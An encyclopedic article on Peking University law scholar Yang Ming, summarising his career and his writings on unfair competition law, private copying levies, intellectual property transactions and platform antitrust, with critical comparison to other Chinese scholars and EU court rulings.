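# Yang Ming (杨明), intellectual property scholar at Peking University Law School: career and writings

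## Education, posts and early work

Yang Ming (杨明) is a Chinese legal scholar who teaches at Peking University Law School in Beijing. Yang works on competition law, internet law and intellectual property law, which gives authors, inventors and traders exclusive rights over their works, inventions and brands. Yang's later writing includes an article on private copying (copying a protected work for one's own use) and work on competition between online platforms.

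According to Peking University Law School's short English profile, *Associate Professor Yang Ming, Intellectual Property Law* (2014), Yang earned a Bachelor of Laws from Zhongnan University of Politics and Law in 1998 and a Master of Laws from Zhongnan University of Economics and Law in 2001. The first university merged with a neighbouring one in Wuhan in 2000 to form the second. He earned a doctorate in law from Renmin University in Beijing in 2004.

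In July of that year Yang became a postdoctoral researcher at Peking University Law School. He held that post until June 2006 and joined the teaching staff the next month. From August 2008 to June 2009 he was a visiting scholar at the law school of the University of California, Berkeley. He was an associate professor when Peking University Law School posted the profile on 17 September 2014. The profile has no date for that promotion and no list of his publications or courses.

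By 2025 Yang was a tenured associate professor (长聘副教授) and doctoral supervisor, according to Peking University Law School's Chinese notice of Yang's *Basic Theories of Intellectual Property Transaction* (2025), an English-language book published by Springer. The author note on booksellers' sites gives Yang's title as "Professor of Intellectual Property Law". The difference is probably one of English usage, because the school writes "Professor YANG Ming is Tenured Associate Professor" in *Faculty Scholarship Highlights*, a newsletter item looking back on 2025, and introduces two of Yang's colleagues the same way. As Yang's employer, the school is the better authority on rank.

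Yang holds three other posts at the university, according to the author note to the 2025 book. He has directed its Internet Law Center and sat on its Academic Ethics Committee since 2022, and he has been executive vice-dean of its Intellectual Property Academy since 2023. The law school's two notices of the book omit these posts. Neither the school nor the author note mentions a journal editorship or an office in a learned society.

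Several Chinese academics share the name 杨明, including a network security specialist with a page at Southeast University and a machine learning researcher with one at Harbin Engineering University, so checking each author's affiliation helps identify Yang's work.

### What intellectual property law covers in China

Article 123 of China's Civil Code lists the things in which a person can hold intellectual property rights: works, inventions, utility models (small technical improvements), designs, trademarks, geographical indications, trade secrets, circuit layouts, new plant varieties and any other subject matter that the law provides for. Separate statutes set the conditions for the main rights. A work must be original to be protected by copyright, an invention must be new and inventive to be patented, and a trademark must distinguish one trader's goods from another's.

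The statutes also limit the rights they create. A patent for an invention lasts 20 years from filing, and copyright in an individual author's work generally lasts for the author's life plus 50 years. Fair use (合理使用) further limits copyright by allowing certain uses without permission or payment. Article 24 of the Copyright Law lists these uses, including personal study, research or appreciation of a published work, quotation, news reporting, and copying in small numbers for classroom teaching. The user normally has to name the author and the work, and the use must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests.

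The United States doctrine of fair use is more open than China's. A US court weighs four factors, including the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the work, and can excuse a use that no legislator foresaw. China's list of permitted uses ends with an item for "other circumstances", but this covers only those that laws and administrative regulations provide.

### The Anti-Unfair Competition Law

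Some valuable creations fall outside all of these statutes. A business that has invested in one may turn to the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which China adopted in 1993. Most of that law deals with specific wrongs, such as passing off one's goods as another firm's, false advertising and the theft of trade secrets. Article 2, the "general clause", more broadly requires businesses to act fairly and in good faith and to respect business ethics, and courts can apply it to conduct that no other article describes.

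Copyright protects a game's particular text, images and music but not its rules as ideas, and Chinese patent law excludes rules for mental activities. If a rival copies a studio's game rules, the studio can still sue under Article 2 and argue that the copying was dishonest by the standards of the trade. If the court agrees, it can order the rival to stop and pay damages, which gives the studio much of what an intellectual property right would have. But Article 2 has no fixed term of protection and no list of permitted uses, so a firm that fails to qualify for copyright could in principle get protection less limited than copyright.

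In *论反不正当竞争法调整范围的扩展* (2010), an article on the widening scope of unfair competition law, Wang Xianlin traced the law to nineteenth-century Europe. French courts relied on general provisions of the civil code, and English courts on passing-off cases. Germany enacted the first dedicated statute in 1896, and the Paris Convention, the main treaty on industrial property, gained a clause on unfair competition in 1900. Wang distinguished the field from antitrust law because unfair competition law mainly concerns particular parties in particular dealings. He wanted Article 2 improved to extend the law's reach, partly because the people it protects had become more varied and the parties to a case no longer had to be close competitors.

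The proper scope of the general clause depends partly on what kind of law it is. In *两大法系背景下的制止不正当竞争保护*, a comparison of the civil law and Anglo-American traditions, Li Mingde (2024) points out that the Paris Convention and the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property treat protection against unfair competition as protection for certain results of intellectual activity. On that reading, the general clause is closely related to copyright and patents.

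Li Yang had taken a much stricter line in *知的財産権の観念について* (2006), an article in Japanese translation on the idea of intellectual property rights. He argued that only statute can create such rights, and that this principle binds judges as well as legislators. He criticised the natural-rights view, which holds that labour by itself entitles people to own what they create, and thought it could expand protection without limit. He held that unfair competition law forbids certain conduct and protects certain interests or advantages, but that winning a claim under it does not give the claimant an intellectual property right, whether named or unnamed.

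The disagreement affects what a claimant must prove in court. If the clause protects creations as such, proving that the defendant copied establishes most of the case. If it regulates conduct, the claimant must also show why the defendant's way of competing was wrong, since copying something that nobody owns is ordinarily lawful. The treaties support Li Mingde, but they do not oblige a court to treat every costly creation as property, and Li Yang's reading better fits the wording of Article 2, which is about how businesses behave.

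By the late 2010s the debate had moved to a series of disputed cases. In *知识产权法与反不正当竞争法一般条款的关系*, on how the general clause relates to the intellectual property statutes, Jiang Ge (2019) lists disputes over sports broadcasts, game rules, live video of gaming contests, elements taken from works, fan fiction and deep links, which lead straight to content inside another site. Some courts had declined to apply intellectual property law in such cases. Courts had looked for a catch-all rule before this debate began. Jiang gives the example of a dispute between two Guangxi newspapers over the use of television listings, where courts relied on the civil law principle of good faith.

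Jiang's objection to overusing the general clause comes from cognitive psychology, where a schema is a stored pattern that lets people deal with a new case by recognising its type. Copyright, patent and trademark law work as schemas for judges, because each contains long experience of one kind of innovation, arranged as a series of questions to ask. A judge who applies the general clause has far less to draw on and must work out almost from scratch whether protection would encourage or obstruct innovation. Jiang therefore treats the clause as a last resort and would rather see the specific statutes developed. This is a good reason to try the statutes first, but it is less help to a judge who has found that none of them fits.

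Liu Jianchen (2025), in *反不正当竞争法一般条款的保护限度*, offers courts a test for how far the general clause of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law should reach. Liu finds that courts tend to overprotect creations that have failed to qualify for intellectual property rights, which harms competitors. He argues that the clause should protect a firm's main market, because the firm needs that much to have any incentive to invest, but not its ancillary markets. Under this test, a rival does not compete unfairly if it uses the firm's results only in an ancillary market, or uses only an independent by-product of the main business.

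Under Liu's approach, a company that collects weather data and sells forecasts to farmers could take legal action against a rival that copied the forecasts and took its customers, but probably not against an insurer that used them to set premiums. To find the boundary, a court would start with an intuitive judgement based on experience, check it against where the company earns its income or invests, and then apply a hypothetical test. Harm would count only if the rival's product substantially replaced the company's own in its main market.

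The test is workable, but it favours settled businesses over changing ones. A firm may collect data for one purpose and later find that another use is worth more, yet a court that looks at present income would class that use as ancillary.

Unfair competition law can also overlap with existing rights. The shape of a bottle, for instance, might qualify as a registered design, as a trademark and as packaging that the public associates with one maker. Chinese research in the Japan Patent Office's *商標法(及び意匠法)からみた不正競争防止法の保護領域*, a comparison of Chinese and Japanese law, deals with such "visual components". One owner may bring several claims against the same copier, or different owners may hold rights in the same object, and the law grants each right on different conditions. The Chinese research treats the solution as a choice of legislative aims and judicial policy, aimed at balancing the parties'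 interests.

### Yang's book on intellectual property transactions

Yang's 284-page book *Basic Theories of Intellectual Property Transaction*, published on 12 July 2025, is about what people do with intellectual property once the law has created it. He criticises Chinese thinking about intellectual property in legislation, court practice and scholarship for neglecting market principles and making little use of research on behaviour. He also finds the existing scholarship unsystematic.

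Yang proposes starting instead with the choices people make. Legal rules define the scope of a right, and so affect what an owner can sell or license and what a buyer will pay. Market conditions affect the same decisions. Yang wants to explain how rules, markets and behaviour interact, and to judge a rule by the transactions it produces as well as by its place in legal doctrine. Someone studying licensing this way would ask why the parties chose a licence over a sale, or a flat fee over a royalty, and whether a different rule would have led to a different bargain.

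The book's chapters follow that plan. Yang starts with the creation of rights and cumulative innovation, in which later creators build on earlier work. Cumulative innovation is a classic difficulty for intellectual property because a strong right rewards the first inventor but raises costs for the next one. He then turns to transactions and to what he calls an insufficient supply of legal institutions. The next chapters cover contract theory and price theory. Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how people make agreements when they cannot foresee everything or have different information, and price theory studies how prices form and influence decisions. Yang then applies these ideas to particular types of transaction.

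The last chapter before the conclusion covers antitrust, returning to the overlap between intellectual property and competition law. A licence can put an invention to wider use, but its terms can also keep rivals out of a market. Yang has written separately on antitrust and online platforms in *平臺經濟反壟斷的二元分析框架*.

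## The 2021 article on private copying

The journal *China Legal Science* (《中国法学》) published Yang's *私人复制的著作权法制度应对：从机械复制到云服务* in its first issue of 2021. The article is about how copyright law should respond to private copying as technology moves "from mechanical copying to cloud services". Yang asks whether China should adopt a private copying levy, a charge on copying devices or blank media that compensates rights holders. A Hokkaido University journal published a full Japanese translation by Sun Yourong in October 2022.

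Many Chinese scholars had called for a levy, but the legislature left it out when it amended the Copyright Law in November 2020. Yang defends that decision. He thinks supporters of levies never proved their economic case, and that technology is now removing the copying that levies compensate for.

### Copying before home recorders

Yang limits private copying to copying by natural persons without a commercial purpose. For most of history, this meant writing out a text by hand. People in ancient Greece and Rome read literature in such copies, and rulers cared only whether the content was lawful.

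Copyright grew out of the printed book trade. From the late fifteenth century, England and some other European states granted printers exclusive privileges to publish. The English book trade's guild originally used the term "copyright" when registering these privileges. The Statute of Anne gave authors a property right in 1710, but it dealt with printing and selling books and did not restrict copying by hand.

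Yang thinks lawmakers had good reasons for this. Copying by hand was slow, and few people had the education to do it, so publishers lost almost nothing. Copiers also worked in private and were scattered, so finding and suing them would have cost a rights holder more than the copies were worth.

This changed in the mid-twentieth century, when copying equipment became cheap enough for households. Cost no longer separated private from commercial copying, and large numbers of home copies could reduce sales. In Yang's title, "mechanical copying" (机械复制) means copying with such equipment. He includes copying to CDs, DVDs and MP3s, because the process is essentially the same, but does not mention artificial intelligence.

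Yang derives from this history the general principle that copyright gives its owner control over the market for a work, not over every act of copying. He divides the acts listed in Article 10 of the Copyright Law into two groups. Copying, adapting and translating prepare a work for the public, while distributing, performing, broadcasting and transmitting it online supply it to the public. In his view, there is no reason to examine a preparatory act under copyright law if the person never puts the result on the market.

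The principle fits the Statute of Anne better than it fits modern statutes. If private copying lay outside copyright, China would not need to list personal study among the permitted uses. Yang answers that fair use covers both uses that take place away from the market, such as private copying, and uses closely tied to it, such as building on an earlier work. For uses tied to the market, fair use saves the later author the cost of negotiating a licence.

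### How countries responded

Most countries let people make private copies, but they differ on whether rights holders should be paid for them. China and South Korea rely on fair use alone. West Germany created the first levy in 1965, and France, Japan and the United States later adopted their own. American rights holders lobbied unsuccessfully in the 1970s for a ban on selling video recorders, but in 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act, which put a charge on audio recorders and blank media. *ストリーミング時代の私的複製*, a 2020 Japanese study by Yeyoung Chang (張睿暎) of levies in the streaming age, lists 33 countries that have them.

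Britain was stricter, treating private copying as infringement. It introduced an exception in October 2014 but lost it in July 2015, which Yang takes as a sign of hesitation and attributes to a second amendment of the statute. According to Chang, however, the High Court struck the exception down after rights holders' groups argued that it broke European Union law by offering them no compensation. The reversal therefore reflects how firmly EU law ties the exception to payment more than the doubts about private copying that Yang sees in it.

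### The levy as a Pigouvian tax

Yang calls the levy on copying equipment a Pigouvian tax in essence, because its supporters want copiers to pay for the sales that rights holders lose to home copying. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxes to correct external costs, which are losses that an activity imposes on others and that the person acting does not pay for. If a factory's smoke costs its neighbours 10 yuan for every unit it makes, a tax of 10 yuan per unit gives the factory a reason to take that loss into account. Governments put the levy on equipment because they can count devices more cheaply than they can watch people.

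He then turns to Pigou's critics. Ronald Coase warned that a government can fix one fault in an economy but do worse damage elsewhere. Steven Cheung thought economists made too much of external costs, since almost everything people do affects somebody else. Contracts, customs and business ethics deal with many of these effects without a tax. Yang concludes that lawmakers should first show that these ordinary remedies have failed to deal with private copying.

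Supporters of the levy should also show that it makes society better off. Yang's test adds up sellers' gains above their costs, buyers' gains above the price they pay, and the revenue from the levy. To pass it, supporters would have to prove that home copying equipment reduced the supply of works and that the levy restored enough of that supply to outweigh the burden on buyers. Yang says that no empirical study has adequately measured what private copying cost rights holders. He gives the example of the American levy, set at 2 per cent of the price with a minimum of 1 dollar and a maximum of 8 dollars, where nobody can tell whether the figures are too high or too low.

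It is fair to demand this of anyone proposing a new charge. But a lack of evidence of a loss does not prove that there was none, and Yang has no measurements of his own showing that levies reduce welfare.

The comparison with a Pigouvian tax is also imperfect. A tax on smoke rises with each unit emitted, but a device buyer pays the levy once, however many songs they copy. The levy therefore does little to discourage copying and works mainly as compensation.

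Economists have another way to justify such a charge. Pigou also discussed lighthouses, whose owners cannot easily collect payment from passing ships. Fisher (2004), in *Promises to Keep*, begins a chapter on an "alternative compensation system" for creators with a similar case, a submerged reef that sailors struggle to see. If songs are like lighthouses, a levy pays for something useful that its supplier cannot fully charge for, and the main question is whether people would make too few songs without the levy. Yang's test would still apply, but his doubts about the size of the harm would matter less.

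### Practical difficulties

Yang also objects to who collects the levies. In Germany, a collecting society, which manages rights for many owners, collects them. In France and Japan, bodies set up by rights holders do this, and in the United States the Copyright Office does. Yang argues that central government should run any charge that works like a tax, because only central government can make the burden fair. This is one of his weaker points, because a government can control the rates and let another body collect the money.

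His point about cost is stronger. A collecting body covers its own expenses before it pays anyone, so rights holders receive less than buyers pay. French law has a dozen articles just to regulate these bodies.

Someone must also decide which products should carry the charge. Photocopiers and video recorders are easy cases, but cameras and phones also have uses other than copying. Products change quickly and their prices fall, so the list of products and the rates need constant revision. Blank media are especially hard to count.

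Japan's levy on video recording, which Chang describes, failed in this way. It covered equipment that converted analogue signals into digital ones. Toshiba sold recorders with only a digital tuner, and in 2011 a court found that the company owed nothing on them. Other manufacturers stopped paying too, and the body that collected the levy dissolved in 2015.

Yang's last objection is that the levy can make people pay twice. A record company pays it when buying blank discs and then pays licence fees for the music it puts on them, although it has made no private copies. He adds that a person who pays the levy and later shares a copy widely may also owe damages. The first case is a real fault, but the second is less convincing because the levy covers the private copy and the damages cover the sharing.

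EU law now deals with part of the problem. Wolters Kluwer's *Exemptions and compensation schemes for commercial users* explains that, under the Court of Justice's ruling in *bluechip v ZPÜ*, member states may require payment only for devices that natural persons use for non-commercial copying, and must provide a way to recover overpaid levies. Law360's *CJEU sets conditions for private-copying levies on device retailers* (2026) reports that retailers can avoid the charge by proving that no private user will copy with the device or that the harm is minimal. These rules help businesses but add paperwork, which supports Yang's point about running costs.

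### A worked example

An invented example shows who pays a levy on devices. One hundred people each buy a device that carries a levy of 5 yuan, and 20 of them use it to copy music. The levy raises 500 yuan, of which the 20 copiers pay 100 yuan and the 80 people who copied nothing pay 400.

A flat levy can therefore take most of its money from people who do no copying. If 30 of the 80 are businesses that get a refund, the levy raises 350 yuan, and 250 of that still comes from private buyers who copied nothing.

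Whether the levy in this example is too high depends on how much each copier costs rights holders in lost sales, which Yang says nobody has established. If the loss were 25 yuan per copier, the total would be 500 yuan and the levy would cover it exactly, though most of the money would come from people who don't copy. If it were 2 yuan per copier, rights holders would receive 500 yuan for a loss of 40.

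It also does not prove that another system would work better. If it cost 30 yuan to find and charge each copier, rights holders would spend 600 yuan to recover 500. Judging the levy as a whole would also require knowing how many people the higher price put off buying the device, how much the collector spent, and whether the extra income led to any new music.

### The case for levies

The best argument for levies is that the alternatives are worse. A government could not enforce a ban on private copying without intruding into people's homes. Rights holders could not negotiate a licence for every home recording, and free copying would leave them with the whole loss. A levy lets people copy lawfully and collects the money from a small number of manufacturers and importers. According to an international survey published by the World Intellectual Property Organization, which Chang cites, levies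 are the only efficient way to compensate authors for widespread private copying.

The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, strengthens this argument. It lets a country permit copying only in special cases, and with the same limits on harm to the author that China places on fair use. A country that permits a lot of copying can cite the levy as a reason the harm is not unreasonable.

Courts can also ask for evidence before they extend a levy. In June 2016 Sweden's Supreme Court ruled that the levy applied to iPhones. It asked whether the phone was particularly suitable for private copying, given its storage, convenience and price, and whether people could be expected to use it for more than trivial copying. Market surveys showed that they already did. This partly answers Yang's complaint about missing evidence, but the surveys measured copying rather than lost sales, and a person who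 copies an album may never have intended to buy another one.

Yang accepts some of this for the era of home recorders, when counting devices was practical and rights holders had few technical ways to protect themselves. The argument for levies therefore depends heavily on whether those conditions still exist. Chang is more sympathetic to the original purpose of levies but also thinks they no longer suit current conditions. Streaming earned 11.4 billion dollars in 2019, or 56.1 per cent of the world's recorded music revenue. Streaming services can record what each customer plays and pay rights holders accordingly, which a levy cannot do. Chang would rather pay creators through contracts and technology, at least for music and video. In Japan, though, discs and other physical products still made up 72.3 per cent of music sales in 2017, so the conditions that justified levies did not disappear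 everywhere at once.

### Digital works and the cloud

Yang argues that digital technology strengthened rights holders as well as copiers. Rights holders can control access to a work with passwords and other technical protection measures, and many countries prohibit helping others bypass these measures. A bookshop cannot stop every visitor from reading a book without buying it, but an owner can charge for each visit online or earn money from advertising. Much of the free use that once took place outside the market is therefore now part of it.

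Yang goes further and says that an unauthorised download from the internet cannot count as purely private use. Yang reasons that because internet users are connected to one another, a copy is either already in the market or very likely to enter it. This is a broad conclusion to draw from a likelihood. Someone who keeps a downloaded song on an unconnected drive has not put it on the market, just as someone who keeps a photocopy in a drawer has not.

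Yang argues that cloud services are displacing what remains of private copying. A content platform stores works on a cloud provider's servers, and users stream them without keeping a copy. He finds that three conditions once made private copying common: people had copying equipment, they liked to keep works for repeated use, and rights holders could not afford to stop them. With cloud services, people need less equipment and have less reason to keep copies, while rights holders can control access at a reasonable cost. The few remaining private copies are too scattered to justify a levy. Yang says that China should not now "make up" a lesson it missed in the age of mechanical copying.

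He also holds that saving a work to the cloud, even to space the user rents, is not private copying as the law defined it in the age of mechanical copying. A year later, the EU's highest court took the opposite view in a case between the collecting society Austro-Mechana and the storage company Strato, ruling that the private copying exception covers copies people store in the cloud for private purposes (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The ‘private copying’ exception under the Copyright Directive applies to the storage*, 2022). Rights holders must receive fair compensation for these copies. Countries need not charge the cloud provider if they arrange the payment in another way (Cabrera Blázquez, *Court of Justice of the EU*, 2022). They could raise it through a levy on phones, for example, but the law firm Wiggin notes that the total must not exceed the possible harm to rights holders.

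The ruling does not bind China, but it shows that lawmakers can extend the older idea of private copying to cloud storage. A song uploaded to a personal account serves much the same purpose as a song on a disc at home.

The same court came closer to Yang's position on 16 April 2026, in a dispute between Dutch collecting societies and hardware manufacturers over whether levies should cover copies that streaming subscribers download to play offline. The court held that such a copy is not a private copy if the user cannot reach it outside the service and the copyright holder can still block access, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice ruled that offline streaming copies do not fall within*. The copyright scholar Séverine Dusollier told Courthouse News that a levy on top of licensed streaming would be "redundant and unjustified", because it would charge twice for the same use.

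Both rulings make sense if the test is who controls the copy. The user controls a file in a personal cloud account, while the streaming company controls an offline song on the user's phone. Yang's argument works well for the offline song but much less well for the personal file.

### Guo Xuejun on competition

In *私人复制的竞争合理性* (2020), Guo Xuejun also rejects levies, but for a different reason. Guo argues that private copying is useful because it forces rights holders to offer something better.

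The first example comes from the American film industry. In 1984 the US Supreme Court ruled in the *Sony* case that people could record television programmes at home to watch later. Film companies then failed to persuade Congress to put a levy on blank tapes. They turned to renting and selling recorded cassettes, which offered more choice than television schedules, and the major studios' revenue from cassettes rose from 280 million dollars in 1980 to 5.1 billion in 1990. Guo thinks that income from a levy would have weakened the companies' incentive to rent and sell cassettes.

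The impressive growth in sales does not prove the point about levies. A studio that receives a fixed levy payment still profits from each extra cassette it sells. The levy would reduce this incentive only if good cassettes cut sales of blank tapes, and therefore levy income, or if the studio became complacent.

Guo's second example is music. In the *Napster* case, American courts found that people who downloaded songs through the file-sharing service infringed copyright. Record companies sued thousands of individuals from 2003, but downloading continued. Apple's iTunes store opened the same year with 200,000 songs at 99 cents each and sold more than 25 million downloads before the year ended. Guo concludes that convenience and low prices won back customers after lawsuits had failed to do so.

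China is the third example. Between 2000 and 2007, pirated copies always made up at least 85 per cent of physical recordings there. In 2015 the government ordered online music services to remove unlicensed songs, and 16 of them took down more than 2.2 million. By 2018 China had the world's seventh-largest music market. The rules on private copying stayed the same throughout, so Guo argues that they cannot have caused the earlier collapse.

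This is good evidence that commercial piracy caused most of the harm. It does not separate the effect of competition from that of enforcement, since the 2015 order also made free songs harder to find. Guo allows for this by attaching conditions. The law must forbid unauthorised commercial copying and private uploading, and online services must filter content to a reasonable extent.

Guo and Yang agree that China can do without a levy, but they disagree about private copying. Yang is content for private copying to shrink as rights holders gain control over access. Guo would have allowed private downloading even in the *Napster* case, because companies with complete control could have kept selling whole albums on CD to people who wanted one song. If Guo is right, the technical control that Yang thinks makes levies unnecessary could also leave consumers with worse products.

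### Later use of the article

Few later works are known to cite Yang's article. The clearest example is Ding Wenjie's *论著作权法的范式转换* (2022), which cites pages 191 to 194 for the history of copyright and uses that history to introduce a different argument. Ding argues that copyright began by regulating competition between businesses, but home copying and the internet brought it into people's private lives. Ding therefore wants lawyers to treat it less as ownership of a thing and more as a restriction on conduct that needs a public justification.

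The two scholars also differ on whether current law is adequate. Yang thinks existing fair use rules can handle the private copying that remains. Ding reads the same rules more strictly and finds they may forbid ordinary acts such as copying documents inside a company. Rights holders rarely sue over these, because they do not find out or a lawsuit would cost too much. Ding doubts that people will respect a law they break every day, and wants courts to interpret it in favour of users.

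Ding also cites two works under the name 杨明: a 2013 article on China's first copyright statute (the Qing code of 1910) and a 2018 Chinese translation of Mark Rose's history of copyright. The translation is probably Yang's, since he relies on Rose's book throughout his own account of how copyright began.

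## Platform competition, data and artificial intelligence

In the article on private copying, Yang judged a levy by whether it made society better off overall. A year later, in *平臺經濟反壟斷的二元分析框架*, on a two-part framework for antitrust in the platform economy, he argued that antitrust law needs a second test alongside welfare. The paper appeared in *Peking University Law Journal* (《中外法学》) in April 2022, on pages 366 to 384 of the journal's 200th issue, probably the second of that year because the journal comes out every two months.

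The first test, the welfare standard, is whether conduct harms welfare, usually through price, output or quality. The second is whether it promotes effective competition. In the abstract, Yang outlines why platforms need to be judged by both tests, but does not define effective competition or give a rule for cases where the tests lead to different results.

### How data can concentrate a market

Yang starts from the premise that platforms lower the cost of searching and matching. A food delivery app, for example, lists nearby restaurants that are open and finds a courier, so customers do not have to telephone restaurants one by one. A platform's ability to compete therefore depends on how well it controls information.

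Yang then turns to indirect network effects, which make a platform more valuable to one group of users as another group on it grows. Diners want an app with many restaurants, and restaurants want one with many diners, but a new platform has neither. Yang treats competition between platforms as basically a contest to handle this problem more efficiently.

Each order adds to a platform's data on what people in a district eat, when they order and how long a kitchen takes. A platform with more data can match people better and so attract more users, who produce more data. Yang concludes that concentrated data can change the structure of competition and concentrate the market. A firm can grow large this way without treating anyone unfairly, so its size alone is poor evidence of wrongdoing.

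The strength of this effect varies. Records from Shanghai are of limited use in Chengdu, and a platform's millionth order probably adds less useful information than its thousandth. If diners keep two apps on their phones, both platforms collect data. Yang's claim is consistent with this variation, since he writes only that data "can" have the effect.

In *平台垄断会抑制创新吗？* (Does platform monopoly inhibit innovation?), Wang Xichen and Qu Chuang put the combined Chinese market share of the four largest firms above 90 per cent in social networking, search and food delivery, and above 80 per cent in e-commerce and ride-hailing. This concentration fits Yang's account, but network effects could have produced it without any advantage from data.

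### What the welfare standard can miss

Yang wants antitrust to look beyond static efficiency, which means making the best use of today's resources, and give more weight to dynamic efficiency, the gains that come over time from innovation. Losses of dynamic efficiency are hard to detect because an authority can observe a price cut but not a product that a failed rival would have launched.

The welfare standard owes its influence to the Chicago School, whose economists changed American antitrust law from the 1960s and 1970s. Gao Wei (2021), who proposes a new public utility theory of platform regulation in *平台监管的新公用事业理论*, credits the school with giving courts a usable standard. The more recent New Brandeis School wants the law to protect the competitive process instead. Lina Khan, one of its leading members, argues that short-term price, output and quality do not reveal all the harm, because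 a platform may offer a cheap, good service until it dominates and then damage competition.

Yang shares the concern about long-term harm but keeps the welfare standard, so his proposal is less radical than the New Brandeis position. It also gives judges more to do. Gao warns that judges have no clear measure when they apply values other than efficiency, and "effective competition" could cause that problem unless it is defined precisely.

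Chinese legislators addressed some of the same concerns soon afterwards. On 24 June 2022 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (2022) adopted *关于修改《中华人民共和国反垄断法》的决定*, its decision amending the Anti-Monopoly Law, which took effect on 1 August. The new Article 9 forbids businesses to use data, algorithms, technology, capital advantages or platform rules for monopolistic conduct that the law prohibits. It lists the means a firm might use, but an authority still needs a way to decide whether the conduct is harmful. Wang and Qu point out that the amendment also made encouraging innovation one of the law's aims. There is no sign that Yang's article influenced the amendment.

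### An exclusive-dealing example

China's best-known platform case was about exclusive dealing. On 10 April 2021 the State Administration for Market Regulation fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for making merchants "choose one of two" (二选一), so they could sell through Alibaba or a rival but not both. Gao thinks the decision showed the government's resolve, but finds its reasoning rough and its empirical analysis insufficient.

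A hypothetical example, not Yang's own, shows how his two tests could give different answers. A city has 1,000 restaurants and two delivery platforms. The larger platform charges restaurants 10 yuan an order but offers to charge 7 yuan to any restaurant that leaves the smaller one. Eight hundred restaurants accept and cut the price of a meal by 2 yuan. Service stays the same.

On 100,000 orders a day, diners save 200,000 yuan and the restaurants gain 100,000. An authority that applied the welfare standard to current price, output and quality would probably allow the deal.

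But suppose the smaller platform needs 300 restaurants to attract enough diners to cover its costs. Only 200 are still free to join, so it closes, even if its software matches diners and restaurants better. An authority testing for effective competition would object, because the smaller platform failed for lack of restaurants, not because of worse service. If only 600 restaurants had signed, 400 would remain and the smaller platform could survive, so both tests would allow the deal.

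A defender of the welfare standard could reply that the authority should also count later years. Once it has no rival, the larger platform might raise its fee until meals cost 2 yuan more than before the offer. If the number of orders stayed the same, each year at that price would cancel out one year of the discount. The authority could also condemn the deal under a welfare test that included this loss.

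The reply is right in principle, but the authority would have to predict how long the discount would last, how far the fee would rise and what the smaller platform might have invented. With the test of effective competition, the authority avoids some of these predictions by checking whether a rival can still reach a workable size.

In *平台垄断行为竞争损害检验的现实困境与理论转型*, on how to test for competitive harm by platforms, Zhang Shaoxuan (2026), a doctoral researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, proposes making that question the centre of the analysis. Zhang Shaoxuan criticises the "equally efficient competitor" test, which authorities use to assess whether a rival as efficient as the dominant firm could survive that firm's conduct, and finds that efficiency is hard to identify on platforms and that the test lacks a benchmark. A new delivery platform, for instance, may look inefficient only because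 it has few users.

Zhang Shaoxuan would ask whether exclusive dealing stops competitors from reaching minimum efficient scale, the smallest size at which a firm can keep its costs competitive. Efficiency remains the main aim of antitrust under this test, but efficiency gains cannot justify conduct that competition would not survive. Yang's abstract gives no such order of priority. In the example, the deal with 800 restaurants would fail the test despite the lower prices. The weak point is the figure of 300, which the two sides would dispute in a real case.

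### Size and innovation

Yang considers it essential to understand how innovation, firm size and market power affect one another. Economists have long disagreed about this, as Zhang Chenying (2021) explains in *公共性视角下的互联网平台反垄断规制* ("Antitrust Regulation of Internet Platforms from the Perspective of Public Character"). Joseph Schumpeter thought large firms and monopolies innovate more because they can bear the cost and risk and hope for monopoly profits. Kenneth Arrow thought competition gives firms a stronger incentive to innovate, because a monopolist already has most of the market and gains little from a new product. Later research found the most innovation somewhere between monopoly and perfect competition.

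Zhang Chenying adds that this debate does not quite fit platforms, because the businesses that use a platform innovate too. A food delivery platform may improve its own software while charging fees that leave restaurants no money to develop new dishes, so counting only the software would miss part of the effect on innovation.

Wang and Qu model platforms, merchants and consumers making decisions over several periods, and distinguish the effects of platform size from those of switching costs. In the model, larger platforms innovate more, and a wider gap in size between platforms raises innovation across the industry. Lower switching costs also raise innovation. They therefore advise authorities to worry less about size and to act firmly against exclusive dealing, which makes switching harder. They would also encourage data portability, which lets users take their data to another service.

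Their results suggest that Yang's two aims, encouraging competition and avoiding harm to innovation, are compatible. An authority could stop a platform from trapping its merchants without reducing the platform's size. However, the results come from a theoretical model and depend on its assumptions. Size and switching costs are also hard to separate in practice. A restaurant with 5,000 reviews on the largest platform may not want to leave even without an exclusive contract.

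### Platforms as public utilities

A year before Yang's article, Gao, who teaches at the same law school, argued that antitrust law alone cannot control large platforms. Ordering a company to stop the conduct and pay a fine does not repair a market that lacks competition. European cases took years of litigation and appeals, and by the end it was often too late to correct the harm.

Gao would also regulate the largest platforms as public utilities, as governments regulate electricity and railways. The idea has a long history in the United States, where the Supreme Court accepted public regulation of private property whose use affects the community at large in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), and Congress began regulating railways ten years later. Gao sees a similar dependence on platforms today, citing WeChat, which has largely replaced older ways of communicating in China.

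Gao's first principle, free competition, would require a platform to be open to all users, avoid favouring its own products and let people move their data. The second, non-discrimination, covers fair prices and terms and requires platforms to disclose how they rank results. The third, consumer protection, includes privacy and people's right to decide how companies use their data. New and small firms could be exempt.

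A specialist regulator would enforce these rules. It could require regular reports, inspect algorithms and station officials inside large companies. Penalties would increase in stages, and the regulator could eventually restrict mergers or order structural changes.

Gao deals with delay better than Yang does. In the delivery example, Gao's regulator could ban in advance any contract that unduly stops restaurants from moving to a competitor. Yang's framework adds a test to antitrust law, which, except in merger review, authorities usually apply after the conduct has begun. By then the smaller platform might have closed.

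Gao and Yang also differ over how much competition can achieve. Gao regards concentration in platform markets as inevitable and doubts that newcomers can break it without a revolutionary technology. Yang thinks data can concentrate a market, but still wants antitrust to encourage competition. Gao's regulator would also protect privacy and serve other social aims that Yang's two tests do not cover.

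Innovation is the harder problem for Gao, because a company that must open its service to competitors may invest less in improving it. A regulator may also become too close to the firms it supervises. Gao acknowledges that earlier utility regulation suffered from such capture, overinvestment and a narrow focus on rates, but accepts the view that the fault lay in how governments applied the idea. A new regulator would still face the same pressures, in an industry that changes faster than railways did.

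### Duties based on public character

Zhang Chenying, of Tsinghua University, keeps the remedy within competition law. Zhang argues that large platforms began as private businesses but have acquired a public character (公共性), which they abuse when they close off data or access to the platform for private gain.

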